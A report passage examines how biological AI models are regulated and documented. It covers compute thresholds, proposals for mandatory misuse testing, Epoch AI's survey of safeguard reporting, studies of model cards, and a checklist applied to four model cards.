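None of the four laws above has a lower limit for biological models, but the 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. ESM3 would have exceeded the lower limit by a factor of almost 11 and ESMC by a factor of 2.4. AlphaFold 3 would have exceeded it too, though its developers could have argued that its main training data were structures, not sequences. Companies would have had to report their security measures and the results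 of their misuse tests to government officials, not to the public.

SB 53 counts the computing used for a model's original training as well as for any later adaptation. A version of a very large language model that OpenAI adapts for biologists can therefore fall under the law, while a specialised DNA model that could do more in a particular area of virology would not.

### Should testing be mandatory?

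In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a *Science* article that preceded their proposal to grade pathogen data, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues argued for closing this gap. They welcomed protein designers' voluntary promises but thought them insufficient, since nobody can enforce them and the people who decline to make them may be the ones whose models most need testing. They wanted governments to require developers of advanced biological models to test for dangerous capabilities before release, using harmless stand-ins for the pathogens of concern.

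The proposal would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power and biological data, and models of any size trained on especially sensitive data, such as new measurements that link a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic. Most academic models would not need testing. The proposal focused on outbreaks large enough to harm people far from the laboratory, because most of that harm would fall on people other than the developer or user.

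Critics of mandatory testing can point out that regulators would be enforcing tests that scientists have not yet agreed on. A law that set a benchmark in 2024 would have done so before anyone had measured how AI agents change what biological tools can do. Testing costs would also burden small laboratories more than companies, and a developer in a country without the rule could still put the weights online. These objections are stronger against a long, fixed list of tests than against a duty to run some suitable test and publish what it was, which would at least give regulators results to build a standard on.

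Compute thresholds are a separate dispute. Their advantage is that a developer knows before training whether a model will cross the line and needs no biological judgement to work it out. In biology, though, the figure is a poor guide to danger, as RFdiffusion's small training run shows. A still smaller model could be more worrying. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of confidential measurements from a dangerous virus:

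6 × 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 1/170,000 of even the revoked 10²³ limit, yet the data would probably belong in the highest Biosecurity Data Level. Training an open model on the viral data its developers excluded also takes little computing, so a rule that counted only the computing used in the new training would not cover it.

Developers can also get the number wrong, as Biohub did in its blog post on ESMC. A compute threshold still makes sense as a simple first filter for very large models, but it should not be the only filter. A rule based on the type of training data would catch the small, specialised models that the threshold misses. To apply that rule, regulators would have to rely on the developer's data record, which is another reason to require a good one.

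### Duties from funders and journals

University laboratories are more likely to face requirements from grants or journals than from AI laws. Most grant and journal requirements cover data or research in general and include little about trained models.

Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. A team that measures 18,000 melting temperatures has to explain where the measurements will go, but the policy does not require a model card. The federal plan to make grant-holders disclose the datasets behind their AI models would add to what is documented about those models, but it would not cover misuse.

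In Britain, the Wellcome Trust and the public research councils for medicine and biology ask applicants to consider whether others could misuse their research. A protein designer applying for funding would have to consider this before training a model, which is earlier than most model cards are begun. The US government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research came closer to addressing AI. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational work that could directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens. A year later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

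Journals ask for more detail, though usually after the model exists. *GigaScience* collects DOME reports on machine-learning methods. The Nature Portfolio journals' reporting form for life-science papers has a dual-use research section, where authors state whether misuse of the work could threaten public health, national security, crops or ecosystems. A developer could copy those answers onto the model card. But many teams post a preprint and the weights on the same day, months before an editor sends them the form.

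## Judging whether biological models are well documented

Most developers of biological models have no legal duty to document misuse risk, and journals usually ask about it after the model is public. Developers therefore largely decide what to publish. The widest survey of what they publish is Epoch AI's 2026 database of 1,196 models.

### How Epoch AI built its database

Sentinel Bio commissioned and funded the work. Epoch AI's staff proceeded in four stages:

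1. They searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv, three online collections of scientific papers, and got about 34,000 results. They added well-known models by hand.
2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each title and abstract and answered yes, no or maybe. Papers marked "yes" or "maybe" went on to a second check of the full text. Software failed to retrieve 643 papers, of which staff downloaded 478 by hand. They left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy.
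3. Gemini 3.0 Flash, another language model, read the remaining papers and recorded each biology model's name, category, size, training data, accessibility and safeguards. It had to support its entries with short quotations.
4. A researcher reviewed the entries for 72 "notable" models. A model could qualify if its paper had appeared in *Nature* or *Science* or had more than 100 citations, if its code had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, or if its creators were prominent. Staff also checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

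A risk assessment counted only if it was a formal process, such as threat modelling or consulting biosecurity experts, and a safeguard counted only if it was a concrete action. Developers got no credit for merely stating that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, or for removing sequences to improve data quality.

### What it found

The counts below are calculated from percentages published by Epoch AI. For example, 2.5% of 1,196 models rounds to 30. Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones, made up 60% of those, or 18, leaving 12 other models.

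| What the developers documented | All 1,196 models | 22 frontier language models | 1,174 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 30 (2.5%) | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Risk-related evaluation before release | 28 (2.3%) | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Any safeguard | 38 (3.2%) | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

Epoch AI's 1.4% matches 17 of the 1,174 models in its whole database that are not frontier language models. A reader might instead take it as a share of the other notable models, because Epoch AI gives it in a sentence about notable models, next to the 95% for frontier language models. But if all 22 frontier language models are notable, only 50 other models are, and 1.4% of 50 is less than one model.

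Safeguards were more common among the notable biological models. Epoch AI found them for 25 of the 72, or 35%, but 21 of those 25 were frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the figure is four out of 50, or 8%.

The two groups also use different safeguards. Of the 21 frontier language models with safeguards, 20 filter requests or outputs and 13 restrict access. Of the 17 other models, only one uses such a filter, six excluded data from training, and 11 use what Epoch AI calls post-training safety techniques. The last figure may partly reflect labelling, because Epoch AI instructed the language model to count output filters as a post-training technique too.

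Universities built most of the models in the database, while companies built a much larger share of the notable ones. This may explain part of the gap, since companies are more likely to have safety teams.

### How far to trust the figures

Epoch AI's staff worked from papers, not model cards, so they counted Evo 2 as having a risk assessment and a data exclusion, although NVIDIA's card for it omits the exclusion. A laboratory would probably be missing from the count if it described a safeguard only on its website, or if it carefully discussed misuse in a meeting but never wrote it up.

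Staff reviewed every safeguard the language model reported and could remove false reports, but they did not do the same for the 1,158 entries where it had found none. If the language model had missed a safeguard in 2% of those entries, the total would rise from 38 models to 61. The share would still be only about 5%, so errors of this size would not change the overall finding.

A more serious problem is that the denominator includes many models for which nobody should expect a formal risk assessment. Nearly half the models design or analyse proteins or small molecules, and many are as harmless as the invented model that predicts the melting temperatures of bacterial enzymes. The Global Risk Index selected 57 of 1,131 tools, about 5%, for detailed scoring. If the same share of the 1,174 models here deserved a formal assessment, that would be about 59 models. Even if all 12 documented assessments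 were of models in that group, they would cover only about a fifth of it.

This estimate is rough, but it is a fairer test than the 1.0% in the table. A better survey would sort the models by risk, then report how many of the riskier ones had an assessment. Epoch AI could probably start with its category for models that predict the properties of pathogens.

As Aharony points out, a catalogue can also record that a developer reports safeguards without revealing what the model enables someone to do.

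### Model cards in general

Surveys of model cards cover all kinds of models, most commonly language models, so they are only a rough guide to how well biological models are documented. They still show which sections developers tend to skip.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. A keyword search of the 32,111 cards found a section on training in 74.3%, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in only 15.4%. The rates were higher among the 100 most-downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

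Cards have since become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on the platform and found cards for 67%. The median card had 238 words, too few to cover most of what a biologist needs. They also found that cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatic text as people adapt one model from another. Derivatives of ESM-2 and other biological models may well follow the same pattern.

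Much of the text about risk in model cards is copied. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that 14% of 450,000 cards from July 2024 mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had text identical to another card's. Only 2,672 cards, about one in 170, had distinct risk sections.

The most popular models appear much better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety information. More than half the cards contained a keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. However, a keyword search cannot distinguish a test result from a general disclaimer, and Chae and colleagues say many safety sections consist of disclaimers.

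The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of sample and the method of counting. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics, while Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in 15.4% of the cards they studied. Even in the better-documented sample of 100, only about 60% of the cards covered out-of-scope uses.

Researchers also seem to disagree about whether popular models have better cards. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords on a model's card, and that who developed the model mattered more. But *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the median card was 451 words long in the top group and 234 in the bottom group.

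Both results can be true. Wu and colleagues counted all words, including those in installation instructions, while Chae and colleagues counted terms related to safety and governance. Chae and colleagues also looked only at models that were already very popular, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The difference in length is also modest. A random model from the popular group would have a longer card than a random model from the unpopular group about 65% of the time.

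A complete model card is weak evidence that the model performs well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 500 models' cards, which found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance. The researchers also tested the models, and the scores they measured sometimes differed from those on the cards.

### A collection of biosecurity statements

Developers who want to write about misuse can consult *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying He and PT Nhean, 2025), a spreadsheet of 10 to 20 examples from biological design tools and other AI models. One tab summarises each tool, and another quotes the original statements.

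The summary records the developer and country, how people use the tool (on their own computer, through an API or on a secure server), whether they have to pay, and whether the weights or code are open. It also sorts tools by function, such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens. The main category lists eight biosecurity actions, and a developer can be credited with several:

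- acknowledging dual-use risk in a statement
- consulting experts
- curating the training data, for example by excluding sequences related to virulence
- evaluating the model for dual-use risk
- adopting or developing a governance framework
- consulting users and other interested people
- recommending safeguards or future work
- publishing evaluation methods or results

AlphaFold 3 gets credit for the statement, the experts, the evaluation and the consultations. But Google DeepMind's biosecurity document for that model contains no test scores, so a reader of the summary alone might expect more evidence than there is. The repository lists publishing results separately from evaluation, which helps to show the difference.

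He and Nhean's list of biosecurity actions is broader than Epoch AI's definition of a safeguard. The repository counts a developer's acknowledgement that someone could misuse a model as a biosecurity action, but Epoch AI's database does not count that alone as a safeguard. Comparisons between the two need to account for these different definitions.

The repository is too small and its examples too carefully chosen to show how common any practice is. Its summaries were last updated in July 2025, so they predate Biohub's "Frontier Safety" sections. The repository is more useful as a source of wording, though a developer who copies a statement without doing the work it describes would add to the duplicated text that Rao and colleagues found.

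### Whether cards change what people do

In the most direct experiment, Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the cards averaged roughly 600 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models kept their poor documentation.

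The researchers estimated the effect as a difference in differences:

effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without them)

Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as general growth in the platform's traffic. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the control group, so the estimated effect was about zero.

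Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were online over the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the increase. The experiment is weak evidence that better cards attract users, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies.

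Downloads are also a poor measure of how well a card informs its readers. If NVIDIA added a warning about human viruses to its Evo 2 card, some virologists would choose another model and downloads might fall, even though the card had helped them choose. In Wu and colleagues' finding about popular models, popularity could also be the cause of longer cards rather than the result, because developers of a popular model get more questions and have more reason to write a long card.

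Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. They asked 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for a realistic task, such as transcribing speech for subtitles. Participants first chose based on short descriptions. They then read an account of a real incident and a report on the models' risks, and could change their choice. Each person did this twice, once with the risk sections of ordinary cards and once with more detailed reports that the researchers generated with a language model.

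Among the developers, 76% changed their choice after reading the ordinary cards and 82% after reading the detailed reports. For designers, the figures were 62% and 70%. Three of the researchers also scored both groups' explanations of their choices higher with the detailed reports. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks, which the team interprets as greater caution.

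These results suggest that people who read about risks take them into account, but the study did not isolate the effect of a card. Participants read about the incident at the same time as the report, so the incident alone might have changed some minds. The team had also picked models with comparable strengths, so participants who switched had not necessarily found a better one. Participants were also paid to read the reports, which a hurried biologist might skip.

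None of these experiments involved biological models or measured misuse. A small trial in biology would be easy to run. Researchers could give 60 biologists a virus protein and a choice of two models, one trained without viral data, and include the warning on that model's card for half of them. If 20 of the 30 biologists who weren't warned chose the unsuitable model and only five of the 30 who were warned did, that would be strong evidence that the warning was worth adding.

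### A reviewer's checklist

A funder, journal editor or careful user can judge a card by asking seven questions:

1. **Uses and limits.** Does the card describe what the model is for and where it is likely to fail?
2. **Training data.** Could another group identify the same data from the sources, versions, filters and counts?
3. **Safety exclusions.** Does the card explain which data the developers left out for safety, or confirm that they left out none?
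4. **Performance.** Does it give scores, name the metrics and compare the model with another?
5. **Separate results.** Does it report results by species, protein family, tissue or another relevant group?
6. **Misuse.** Does it state which threat the developers considered, what they found and what they decided?
7. **Version.** Is it clear which version the text and scores apply to?

The reviewer answers "yes", "partly" or "no" and writes down the reason, so that the developer can correct a mistake or fill a gap. Reviewers need to check the licence separately because they have to read the terms themselves. AlphaGenome's code and weights, for example, have different terms.

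A reviewer should also check whether the figures are plausible. NVIDIA's *Evo2 40b NIM microservice*, a copy of the Evo 2 card, states that the model can generate sequences of at least "1M kb", which is a billion letters of DNA. In a blog post, NVIDIA gives the model's maximum context as 1,048,576 letters, about a thousandth of that length, so someone probably confused the units.

The table applies the checklist to four cards. The marks for Evo 2 draw on several copies of NVIDIA's card, including *arc / evo2-40b*, which gives the version number. A reader who finds only one copy might learn less.

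| Question | ESM3-open (Biohub) | Evo 2 (NVIDIA) | AlphaGenome (Google DeepMind) | ESMFold2 (Biohub) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and limits | **Partly:** describes the task, but no limits | **Partly:** lists uses, one with an implausible length; no warning about human viruses | **Yes:** warns about distant DNA elements and personal genomes | **Yes:** names weak points, such as disordered regions of proteins |
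| Training data | **Partly:** gives counts, but names no databases | **Partly:** gives sources, thresholds and counts, with errors and omissions | **Partly:** names sources and the missing tissue data, but no release numbers or filters | **Partly:** names two databases and a cut-off of September 2021, but no filters or counts |
| Safety exclusions | **Partly:** removed viral data and "some proteins"; no numbers or list date | **No:** omits the exclusion of viruses | **Not applicable:** human and mouse DNA only | **No:** no statement either way |
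| Performance | **No:** no scores | **Partly:** one accuracy test, with no competing model | **Yes:** 37 results, each against a named competitor | **Partly:** names benchmarks and a competitor, but gives no scores |
| Separate results | **No:** no results of any kind | **No:** the accuracy test covers one human gene | **No:** no results by tissue | **Partly:** mentions two kinds of protein complex, without figures |
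| Misuse | **No:** lists safeguards, but no assessment or test | **No:** Arc's checks on viral sequences are in its paper | **No:** no section on misuse | **Partly:** reports an assessment and a decision, but no findings |
| Version | **Partly:** one named version, but no date or licence history | **Partly:** version number and release date, but accuracy scores only for smaller models | **Partly:** identifies the model behind the variant scores; the track scores come from related versions | **Partly:** lists two variants, but compares only one with a competitor |

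Adding up the marks would be misleading, because the questions matter more for some models and users than for others. The lack of a misuse section is a small fault in AlphaGenome's card but would be much more serious for a model that designs viral proteins. A virologist could lose weeks of work because the Evo 2 card lacks one sentence about viruses, but might never need to know how the model's plant genomes were filtered.

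Some marks, such as those for Evo 2, would also improve if the reviewer counted the accompanying papers. A reviewer can fairly mark the card alone to judge what an ordinary user will see, or include the papers to judge how carefully the developers worked, but should state which they did.

Several of the gaps would take only minutes to fill. NVIDIA could add the exclusion, and Biohub could state whether it left any data out of ESMFold2's training. A Hugging Face employee wrote a whole card for someone else's model in 40 minutes, so the models' own developers could make these corrections in less time.
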